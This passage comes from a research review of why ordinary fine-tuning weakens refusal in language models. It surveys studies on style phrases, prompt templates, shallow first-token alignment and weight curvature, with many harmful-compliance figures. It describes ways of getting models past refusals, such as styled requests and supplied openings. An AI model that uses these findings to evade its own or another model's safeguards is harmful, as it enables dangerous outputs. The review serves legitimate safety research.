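The hypothesis is that, for many difficult tasks, this length is small once a pretrained model is available. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. The style view only requires the hypothesis to hold for refusal. But the experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, not refusal, so the amount of information needed to install or remove refusal hasn't been measured in this way.

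### Style phrases in harmful requests

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, first looked for an effect of style in models as their developers had released them. Many test requests combine a harmful subject with a phrase about the form of the answer. Mistral-Nemo refused "chemical warfare agents" alone but complied when "create a list of" came before it.

Xiao and colleagues collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets. They had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core intent, using only words from the original, and gave both versions to 36 models from seven families. Of the 36 models, 32 complied with the full requests more often than with the core alone. The gap was widest in the Mistral models and small or reversed in some Llama and Gemma models. Neither the size of a model nor its release date predicted the gap. Two other judge models gave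 similar results.

However, the cut removed more than style. One original request asked the model to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and the shortened version read "Exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system." The user wanted a script, so removing that phrase changes the request. A bare noun phrase may not read as a request at all, and a model could reply with a harmless encyclopedia entry.

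A smaller controlled test avoids this problem by adding style instead of removing it. Xiao and colleagues put each of 50 core intents into six forms. Averaged over the 36 models, asking for Shakespearean English raised harmful compliance by 28.7 points, a news story by 13.4 and a poem by 10.2. Asking for a legal document raised it by 5.1 points, though fewer than half of the models showed any rise, and asking for a list raised it by only 1.5. Lists were common among the damaging examples that He and colleagues found using gradients and representations, so if lists are a particular danger, most of it must come from training on them.

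Two other measurements may help explain why style phrases matter. When a transformer model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. For every model except GPT-4o mini, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the average attention on the tokens of the harmful intent from the average on the tokens of the style phrase. Models with a larger difference tended to show a larger rise in compliance, with a rank correlation of 0.456. The second measurement used the OLMo models, because their instruction-tuning data are public. Style phrases that raised compliance shared more two-word sequences with those data than did the style phrases in requests that still failed to get harmful help.

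Both findings are correlations. Models from one family share data and design, so the 35 models amount to far fewer independent cases. The Mistral models, for example, rank high on both attention and compliance. The correlation also disappeared on two of the seven test sets. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behavior, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A causal test would be to reduce the attention on the style phrase and check whether refusal returned. The overlap with OLMo's training data has a similar weakness, because phrases common in instruction data are also common ways of asking for things.

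### Training in one style and testing in others

The second experiment by Xiao and colleagues is the most important evidence for the style view because it manipulated the training data. They took 1,000 Alpaca instructions that had nothing to do with lists or poems, reduced each to its core intent, and rewrote it as a request for a list or a poem, with the style phrase at the start or the end. Of two further versions, one kept the original, varied wording and the other had no style phrase. GPT-4o wrote answers to suit each version, and the researchers removed any with safety-related content. Every training set therefore covered the same subjects.

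They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two epochs, with 128 examples per step and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate Guo and colleagues used. Training took only about 16 updates. They then put the 2,134 harmful requests into the same six forms, tested every trained model on every form, and repeated the whole experiment three times.

Harmful compliance rose most sharply when the test requests matched the style of the training data. The rise became prominent after the first training checkpoint, at about 400 examples. It made little difference whether the style phrase came first or last. Replacing half of the styled examples with style-free versions of the same instructions largely prevented the increase, and training on the original, varied wording caused the smallest overall rise. Matching styles had the same effect with requests for news stories and legal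 documents.

A follow-up tested whether the model had only learned to react to particular words. After the model was trained on requests that began "Create a list to", it also complied more often with harmful requests that asked for a list without using any of that wording. The increase was considerably smaller when training and test requests shared only the opening word "Create". The model had apparently linked answering to the kind of reply requested, so "style" in these results means more than particular words.

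Matched training has a large effect in other models too. Later in the study, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six forms. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, on requests in the same form as the training data.

| Model | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +26.9 | +29.1 | +39.7 | +70.5 | −6.0 | +11.4 |
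| Llama-3.1-8B | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7.5 | +28.2 | +1.6 | +43.7 | +16.0 | +2.9 |

Qwen's drop for Shakespearean English probably reflects how often the model already complied with such requests before training. Gemma hardly changed after training on news or code, so matching the style does not always have much effect.

The experiment cannot separate learning to comply with a kind of request from learning to write a kind of reply, because requests for lists came with lists as answers. Training also improved the models' harmless answers in the matched style and generally worsened them in the others. Some of the extra harm in matched styles could therefore come from better writing, if the judge rates fluent answers as harmful more readily than clumsy ones.

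### Prompt templates

The form of a request also includes the prompt template, which is fixed text that a developer puts around each request and the user never sees. It includes the chat template's markers and any system prompt. Before the work on style phrases, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the template used in fine-tuning affects when refusal fails.

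They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six epochs under several templates and tested each model under all of them. The plain template contained only the chat markers. The Alpaca template added the standard wording used with the Alpaca dataset, and the safety template added Meta's system prompt, an instruction to be helpful but safe. Their test set, DirectHarm4, has 400 harmful requests of kinds that fine-tuned models often answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave the top score for harmfulness, averaged over three seeds.

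| Template in training | Tested with plain | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| plain | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| safety | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

Using the safety prompt during both training and use gave a harmful-compliance rate of 18.08%. Leaving it out of training and restoring it for use gave 1.08%. This made mathematics accuracy slightly lower, at 30.0% instead of 33.5%, compared with 6.5% before training. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly, with a harmful-compliance rate of 27.00% when the safety prompt was present throughout and 4.50% when it was present only in use.

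A style account explains this by treating the template as part of the form of every training request. Training on thousands of requests in one template, each followed by a direct answer, raises $A_s$ for that template, and less of the habit carries over to a different one. The table fits this account well, because the highest rate in each column belongs to the model trained with the same template. In the first column, where no test included a safety prompt, a change of template still lowered harmful compliance from 11.00% to 8.08% or 6.83%.

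The very low rates in the last column probably have another cause as well. A model trained with a safety prompt before each of thousands of mathematics problems may learn that the prompt has no bearing on the answer. A model trained without the prompt has no chance to learn to ignore it. Consistent with this, refusal still weakened when a model was trained with one safety prompt and tested with a differently worded one. Lyu and colleagues wrote that they did not understand the mechanism well.

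They also built 100 harmful requests that begin like a GSM8K word problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behavior. Under the plain template, the original Llama complied with 4 of them and the GSM8K-trained model with 22. With the safety template throughout, the number rose from 0 to 38. On AdvBench, whose requests are short direct commands, a GSM8K-trained model under the plain template complied with only 0.26%. The disguised requests all share one harmful aim and may be harder to recognize as harmful, but the original model refused nearly all of them.

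This result affects how to read the contrast between instruction-style and task-style data, because the test requests Cao and colleagues used resemble Alpaca's instructions much more than arithmetic problems or exam questions. If training on GSM8K mainly affects requests that look like GSM8K, those tests would miss much of the damage. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) raises the related concern that training models to give yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers can spoil their free-form writing, which makes ordinary safety tests hard to interpret. The paper suggests rewriting the tests in the format of the training task.

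Later evidence on templates is more limited. Xiao and colleagues tested Lyu's method, among other defenses, on newer models. After training on Dolly, harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B rose by 41.6 points with no defense and by 11.2 with a safety prompt added only after training. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose by 33.8 points without the safety prompt and fell by 1.4 with it. The method failed in Qwen2.5-3B, where compliance rose by 37.6 points with the safety prompt and 29.5 without it. Xiao and colleagues did not train any model with the safety prompt in place, so their results lack the comparison that made the original result striking. They show that a safety prompt often helps a fine-tuned model, which could be true whatever the training template was.

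Latif and colleagues used the opposite arrangement for safety training. They included a safety prompt while teaching a small reasoning model to refuse, then removed it for testing, and the model still gave fewer unsafe responses than before the training. Behavior learned with one prompt template can therefore carry over to another, at least when the training targets refusal itself. Small differences between templates call for caution, because Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning setup could shift safety scores by surprising amounts. The gap between 18.08% and 1.08% is far larger than the variation across Lyu's three seeds, but the gap between 8.08% and 6.83% is too small to interpret.

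### Harm that spreads to other styles

In the experiment with 1,000 examples, Xiao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose for every combination of training and test style. List training caused the largest overall rise, including on requests that did not ask for a list. Training therefore changed more than $A_s$, since a change to $A_s$ alone would have left refusal intact on requests in every other form.

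Their results for legal documents are even harder to reconcile with a narrow effect of style. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 legal-style examples raised harmful compliance by 56.7 points on legal-style requests, by 52.3 points on the original, unstyled requests, and by an average of 56.3 points across all six forms of request. The average increase for the five forms that didn't match the training style was therefore about 56 points, so matching made almost no difference.

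By contrast, news-style training raised compliance by only 0.8 points on the original requests and 1.6 on average across the six forms. Since the same study reports a rise of 34.2 points on news-style requests, compliance must have fallen by about 5 points on average in the other five forms. That would contradict the general rise in the smaller experiment. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, and neither is a firm basis for judging how widely compliance rises.

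The evidence from prompt templates is also mixed. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama on OpenOrca's general instructions and tested it with the Alpaca template, harmful compliance was between 42.50% and 45.75% for all three training templates, so matching the training and test templates made little difference. These are single runs, but the effect of open-ended data may carry over between templates more easily than the effect of arithmetic data.

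Language is also a surface feature, and the multilingual studies partly support the style view. The relative shift was usually larger in the training language than in English, but harmful behavior also spread to Thai and Vietnamese in a model trained on neither language.

A broader version of the style view can account for some of this spread. Perhaps the model learns a way of replying that it then uses for every kind of request. A model that has learned to open with the first item of a list may do so even when nobody asks for a list, and the opening words largely determine whether a reply becomes a refusal. Results on Alpaca are weak evidence for this view. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on all 52,000 Alpaca instructions with new answers by GPT-4o, harmful compliance rose by only 4.8 points. It rose by more than 33 points in every run in which Cao and colleagues trained the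 same model on the original answers. GPT-4o's answers are probably closer in style to what an aligned model would already write, which would leave less style to learn. But Xiao and colleagues also used a much lower learning rate and different test requests. A proper test would be to train the model separately on each set of answers, with the same instructions and settings, and record how the replies to harmful requests begin.

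## The view that refusal is fragile under almost any training

On the fragility view, refusal weakens mainly because safety training instills it only shallowly, and the content of the new data matters less. Training on ordinary examples weakens refusal just by changing the weights, and it does so before it weakens abilities the model has learned more thoroughly.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) offers some evidence that safety training makes only shallow changes to a model. Using artificial data, it found that three methods of safety training barely change the weights of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's representation separately. A small change could still be durable, so researchers have looked for what makes refusal easy to disturb, both in the first tokens of the answer and in the weights.

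### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They tested the effect of such openings by supplying the first words of each answer for two base models without safety training. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave the top score for harmfulness.

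| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, people who say they can't help rarely then help, so a base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun. Safety training could therefore succeed by teaching the model only the opening words of a refusal.

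To check whether it works this way, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For request $x$ and the answer $y_{<k}$ before position $k$, it is

$$D_k=\sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

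where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, it is only about 0.02.

Along harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests, the predictions of the aligned Llama and Gemma models diverged from those of their base models much more over the first few tokens than later. Partway through a harmful answer, an aligned model predicts nearly the same next words as its base model, so an answer that doesn't open with a refusal may well continue as the base model's would.

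Later work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers teach safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment as shallow, but its own method trains the model to assess a request before answering, which spreads the divergence over the assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that the divergence stays high at later tokens. If shallowness causes the loss of refusal, models trained in these ways should lose less of it when fine-tuned on ordinary data.

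### Why safety training favors the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical argument for why training on whole refusals mostly changes their first tokens. As in the simple model of compliance, the push from training is largest where the target is least probable. If the correct next token has probability $p$, training pushes up its score $z$, from which the model computes that probability, by an amount proportional to

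$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p$$

Before safety training, the first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.02, so the training push on that word is 0.98 (one minus the probability). Once the answer reads "I cannot help with", the next word might have a probability of 0.99, so the push is only 0.01 and the model has little left to learn about the rest of the sentence.

The formal version assumes that, after some position in the answer, the base model gives every correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the predictions at those positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the weights affect the scores. The first update therefore hardly changes these predictions, so the correct tokens stay highly probable and the next update hardly changes the predictions either. Lyu and colleagues extend this argument to a fixed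 number of steps of supervised or preference training, provided the learning rate is small enough.

Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. In the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, the average probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the opening but leveled off at around 0.5 instead of near 1, so later tokens still contribute substantially to training. The argument explains why safety training might favor the opening, but not why it would leave the rest of the response unchanged.

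*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes another reason that refusal is fragile. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights that shape them receive gradients from many terms in the loss. Later tokens affect fewer terms, so the weights that shape them receive weaker updates.

### How ordinary data disturb the opening

Safety training also teaches a model how to open helpful answers. Llama 2 often starts with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the responses in many fine-tuning datasets start with the answer itself. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two such datasets, SAMSum and SQL Create Context, which contains requests for database queries. The gradients were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones because the model assigned such high probability to its usual openings. Qi and colleagues suggest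 that the resulting updates also disturb refusals, which depend on the same first few tokens.

Most of the increase in harmful compliance came in the first ten training steps. On SAMSum, the rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and was 25.5% after more than 600. On the database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end of training.

Qi and colleagues then repeated the training with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a copy of the model that they had trained to switch to a refusal even after a harmful answer had begun. All runs used full fine-tuning. The table gives harmful compliance in percent.

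| Ordinary data | Standard training | With warm-up | Standard training after deeper safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Ten gentler training steps prevented most of the damage, and scores on all three tasks stayed within 0.2 points of those from standard training. Both methods used the same examples, so the content of the examples can't be enough on its own to cause the damage.

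The large gradients on the opening tokens may not fully explain why the first steps matter so much. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales gradients so that its first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Large gradients on the opening tokens would therefore affect the direction of that step more than its size. A warm-up makes the step smaller whatever its direction, so the success of warm-up doesn't show that the opening tokens are responsible.

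Qi and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the loss to discourage large shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens. Without a warm-up, this reduced harmful compliance after training on database queries from 15.4% to 2.0%, but after training on SAMSum the rate was still 23.1%. The constraint has no effect in the first step, because the model hasn't changed yet, and they suggest that the early updates may cause the damage before the constraint takes effect.

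The results after deeper safety training fit the shallow-alignment account better. That training used 256 harmful requests. For half of them, the target refusal followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and for the rest it came at the start as usual. The extra refusals might have helped wherever they began. But when Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 ordinary refusals, it still lost most of its refusals after harsher training on Alpaca. This suggests that depth matters, though a fair comparison would use the same model and settings for both kinds of safety training.

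### Curvature and Fisher information

Refusal could also be fragile because it depends on a few very sensitive directions in the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the aligned model's weights and $\Delta\theta$ a small change to them. The model's answers to harmful requests then diverge from the original ones by approximately

$$D(\Delta\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\mathsf T}F\,\Delta\theta$$

There is no term proportional to $\Delta\theta$ itself, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the weights haven't changed. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. It describes the curvature at that minimum, meaning how steeply the divergence rises as the weights move away in each direction. It can be calculated from gradients:

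$$F=\mathbb E\bigl[g\,g^{\mathsf T}\bigr],\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)$$

The average is over harmful requests $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each is the curvature along it. A step of length $\alpha$ in that direction changes the model's behavior by about $\tfrac12\lambda\alpha^2$. With a step of 0.1, the change is 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 100 but only 0.00005 if $\lambda$ is 0.01. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

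Guo and colleagues estimated these curvatures in Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. They analyzed each weight matrix separately and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues. The top direction accounted for 49.1% of their sum for refusal and 27.1% for science knowledge. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. Refusal therefore depends on fewer directions than science knowledge, but part of the contrast may come from the test data. Refusals tend to be more alike than answers to science questions, and similar answers would produce gradients that point in similar directions.

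Guo and colleagues then followed the sharpness through training. Extra safety training reduced it about a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix, while it fell further in many middle layers. In a model trained on the science questions instead, the same fine-tuning raised the last layer's sharpness for that task by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that ordinary data disrupt a late step that turns recognition of harm into refusal, and they support this with tests on the model's internal activity.

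The increase in sharpness could be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues calculated the gradients for fixed refusals, not for answers sampled from the model. When a model gives the correct tokens a high probability $p$, $1-p$ is small, and so are their gradients. Safety training would therefore lower the measured sharpness by making refusals more likely, and any training that made them less likely would raise it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content. This seems at odds with a large local change, although the two papers measure different things.

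Guo and colleagues tested an optimizer designed to find flat regions, which should help if sharpness matters. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, it lowered harmful compliance from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama. With 5,000 examples, it made little difference in either model.

They also tested whether refusal is more fragile than other abilities. Llama scored 90.9% on a set of science questions after training on them, and 77.4% after further fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a much smaller change than the one in refusal. But Llama had scored 92.6% before it trained on the questions, so that training had added no ability to lose. Qwen's knowledge of a set of news articles is a better comparison, because training had raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered that score only to 37.9, so Qwen kept most of what it had recently learned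 while losing most of its refusals.

### Robust in some directions and fragile in others

A model's safety can be sensitive to weight changes in a few directions without being sensitive to every change. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on earlier work that found a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model where random weight changes leave its safety intact. They measured how far they could move three models in each of two directions before safety failed. One direction ran from the base model to the aligned model, and the other came from fine-tuning on harmful data.

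| Model | Tolerated change along the alignment direction | Tolerated change along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

Llama tolerated a change 13 times as large along the alignment direction, and Gemma one about 67 times as large. Movement at right angles to the alignment direction, which Yang and colleagues describe as dangerous, can't be the whole explanation, because their random directions were also almost at right angles to it and random changes are fairly safe. Nikkumbh and colleagues' multilingual experiment supports this, since random changes as large as those from fine-tuning produced no detectable loss of safety. To explain why refusal is fragile under almost any *training*, we therefore need to explain why training so often moves the model in the sensitive directions.

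### How an update can bend into a sensitive direction

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can start out harmless and still curve into the sensitive directions as training continues. If ordinary updates behaved like random ones, they should be harmless. In a model with 8 billion weights and ten sensitive directions, a random update would on average have only about one part in 800 million of its squared length in those directions.

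Their theory uses the Fisher information $F$ for one safety behavior, such as refusal. Let $P$ be the projection onto its $d$ most sensitive directions, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in them. At the aligned weights, let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. The theory requires all of the following:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are each at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
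- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert\ge\gamma$.

Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path $\theta(t)$ that always follows the downhill gradient. Its first moments are

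$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does. The paper's proof gives a lower bound on the movement in them, weighted by curvature:

$$\bigl\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\bigr\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\,t-O(t^3)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Because damage grows with the square of this movement, they conclude that early in training the damage grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$.

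A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the effect. Suppose refusal depends only on $b$, so that the damage is $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$ with $\lambda=100$, and the fine-tuning loss is

$$L(a,b)=-a-ab$$

Training starts at $a=b=0$, where the downhill direction is $(1,0)$. The first step changes only $a$, so checking the initial gradient would not reveal any danger. But the downhill direction in general is $(1+b,\;a)$, so once $a$ is positive, training raises $b$ too. Solving for the path gives $a=\sinh t$ and $b=\cosh t-1$, so $b$ is close to $t^2/2$ while $t$ is small.

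| Training time $t$ | $a$ | $b$ | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16 ($2^4$). If the gradient had pointed partly along $b$ from the start, doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by only about 4, but the damage would have been greater at first.

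The general result is less secure than this example. The lower bound applies only after a delay, once the $t^2$ term exceeds the $\varepsilon t$ term. The proof also leaves an error term of order $t^3$ in the damage, which can be larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. That error is zero in the example because the damage is exactly quadratic, but the proof doesn't show that it is negligible in a real model. The theory also requires sharp curvature at the aligned weights, yet Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training greatly reduced the curvature.

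The measured rates also don't show the predicted acceleration. In Cao and colleagues' runs that weakened refusal, the median rise in harmful compliance only doubled between 25 and 50 steps, rather than increasing sixteenfold as predicted, and then slowed. This doesn't refute the theory, which covers only the earliest part of training and measures changes in probability, not compliance rates. A proper test would track the probability of refusals over the first few steps.

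The theory also doesn't explain why models drift toward compliance. Its premise is that the aligned model is optimal, so any change in the model's answers to harmful requests counts as damage. This is reasonable for a model that refuses 99% of such requests, since it can hardly refuse more. But Ministral-8B complied with about a quarter of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and its compliance rate could have moved either way. Training on instruction-style data always raised that rate, so something in the data must have influenced the direction.

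### Training settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't inevitably damage safety, and that the damage often comes from poor training choices. They reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training. If $\theta_k$ are the weights after step $k$, a standard form of this average is

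$$\bar\theta_k=m\,\bar\theta_{k-1}+(1-m)\,\theta_k$$

with $m$ slightly below 1. The average moves slowly away from the original model, and a single abrupt update has little effect on it. In experiments with Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, Kim and colleagues found that this method largely avoided the safety problems and did better than existing methods that need additional safety data.

The warm-up experiment by Qi and colleagues supports this argument, and so does their mathematics result. He and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same model on 100 GSM8K problems, which raised harmful compliance to 41.0%. Qi and colleagues trained on the whole dataset for three passes, with less than half the learning rate and larger batches, and found 3.3%. The two studies used different test requests, but both counted only answers with the top harmfulness score. Full fine-tuning on mathematics therefore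 doesn't have to cause a large rise in harmful compliance.

Training at a low learning rate can preserve refusal on other data too. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-7B at a quarter of the rate they used for Llama, with no special protection. Its harmful compliance was 1.8% before training, 2.0% after SAMSum and 2.8% after the database queries, and its task scores still improved substantially.

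These results weaken the claim that almost any training breaks refusal, but they fit the idea that refusal is fragile, since a more robust behavior would depend less on how the first ten steps went. But settings can't explain everything. Alpaca weakened Llama's refusals even under Meta's official recipe, and Cao and colleagues found that different datasets had very different effects under identical settings.

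### Why datasets differ if refusal is fragile

The most serious objection to the fragility view is that datasets differ in how much they weaken refusal. Training on GSM8K weakened it in only one of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested, but should have done so in most of them if nearly any training were enough. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 harmless news-classification examples, only 2.4% of the model's answers to malicious requests were unsafe.

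Guo and colleagues reply that the data affect how severe the damage is, but not whether it happens. Using a method based on He and colleagues' work, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 supposedly safest Alpaca examples, those whose gradients were least like those of harmful examples. Harmful compliance reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Training can therefore severely damage refusal even without the most suspicious examples in an instruction dataset. But all the examples came from Alpaca and the training was harsh, so the experiment doesn't show that refusal would fail after training on arithmetic or multiple-choice questions.

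Springer and colleagues argue instead that the damage depends on how strongly a task's curvature couples to the sensitive directions, which need not match how similar the data look. They fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of their answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for ordinary data.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
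|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

Training on mathematics damaged safety more than training on random Alpaca examples in Qwen, but less in Llama. Ranking datasets by content alone could not explain that reversal, but coupling could, since it may differ between models. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness scores after LoRA training on SAMSum and GSM8K were both 1.10, slightly below the original model's 1.11.

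Springer and colleagues then tested whether the geometry predicts the damage. They measured how far each model's weights had moved in the directions to which its safe answers were most sensitive. In full fine-tuning, the weights moved farther in these directions on openly harmful data and bad advice than on most ordinary datasets. This measure didn't clearly distinguish the selected Alpaca examples from the other ordinary data, even though those examples raised Llama's score to 3.70. With LoRA, it showed no clear relationship to harmfulness.

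The overlap also doesn't test the theory's main claim. It is calculated from the total change in weights after training, so it can't distinguish an update that curved into a sensitive direction from one that pointed there at the start. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the coupling $\gamma$, because the second derivatives would take too much computation in models of this size. Coupling remains a possible but undemonstrated reason for the differences between datasets until someone measures it before training and uses it to predict which datasets will do damage.

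## Whether the model still recognises harmful requests

A model that answers more harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning may no longer be able to tell them apart from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before and answer anyway. Either change could produce the same rise in harmful compliance, so the compliance rate alone can't show which has happened. Developers would have to teach the model again which requests are harmful if it has lost the distinction, but would otherwise only have to get it to act on the distinction it still makes.

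The answer also tests the forgetting hypothesis, one of the two causes that Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested in the first report. Researchers still describe the effect this way, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), for example, calls it "a form of catastrophic forgetting in alignment". The strong form of the hypothesis is that new training overwrites the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A weaker form is that the model keeps this distinction and loses only its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

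Under the instruction-following view, the model should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because training raises its general readiness to answer, $C$, and leaves $R(x)$, the pull of each request toward refusal, unchanged. The same should be true under the style view, in which training changes how replies begin. The fragility view is consistent with either result. If any new training erodes earlier learning, recognition could fade along with refusal. But if safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, ordinary data could weaken refusal by disturbing only those tokens, leaving recognition intact. The similarity view gives no firm prediction, because training that acts like weak harmful training could blur the two kinds of request or just make harmful answers more probable.

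### Where a model encodes harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that aligned models encode harmfulness and refusal at different points in the input. They compared representations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its reply. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted resembled other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the end of the template.

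To check that models use these representations, Zhao and colleagues changed them while the model ran. They gave the model harmless instructions and asked after each one whether the instruction could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding a vector pointing from harmless toward harmful requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding a refusal vector generally left the answer at "No", although the same vector makes models refuse harmless instructions. An aligned model can therefore refuse a request without judging it harmful. The researchers also found that the harmfulness representation hardly changed even when training had taught a model to accept harmful requests.

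### Frozen probes in 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues examined both positions in all 138 of their fine-tuned models. They used 720 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and 720 harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, which they had kept out of the training sets. They fitted a linear probe for each layer and position of each original model on 432 requests of each kind and kept the other 288 of each kind for testing.

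They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to the fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the model still encodes the information in the same way, whereas training a new probe for each version would show only that the information was still present somewhere.

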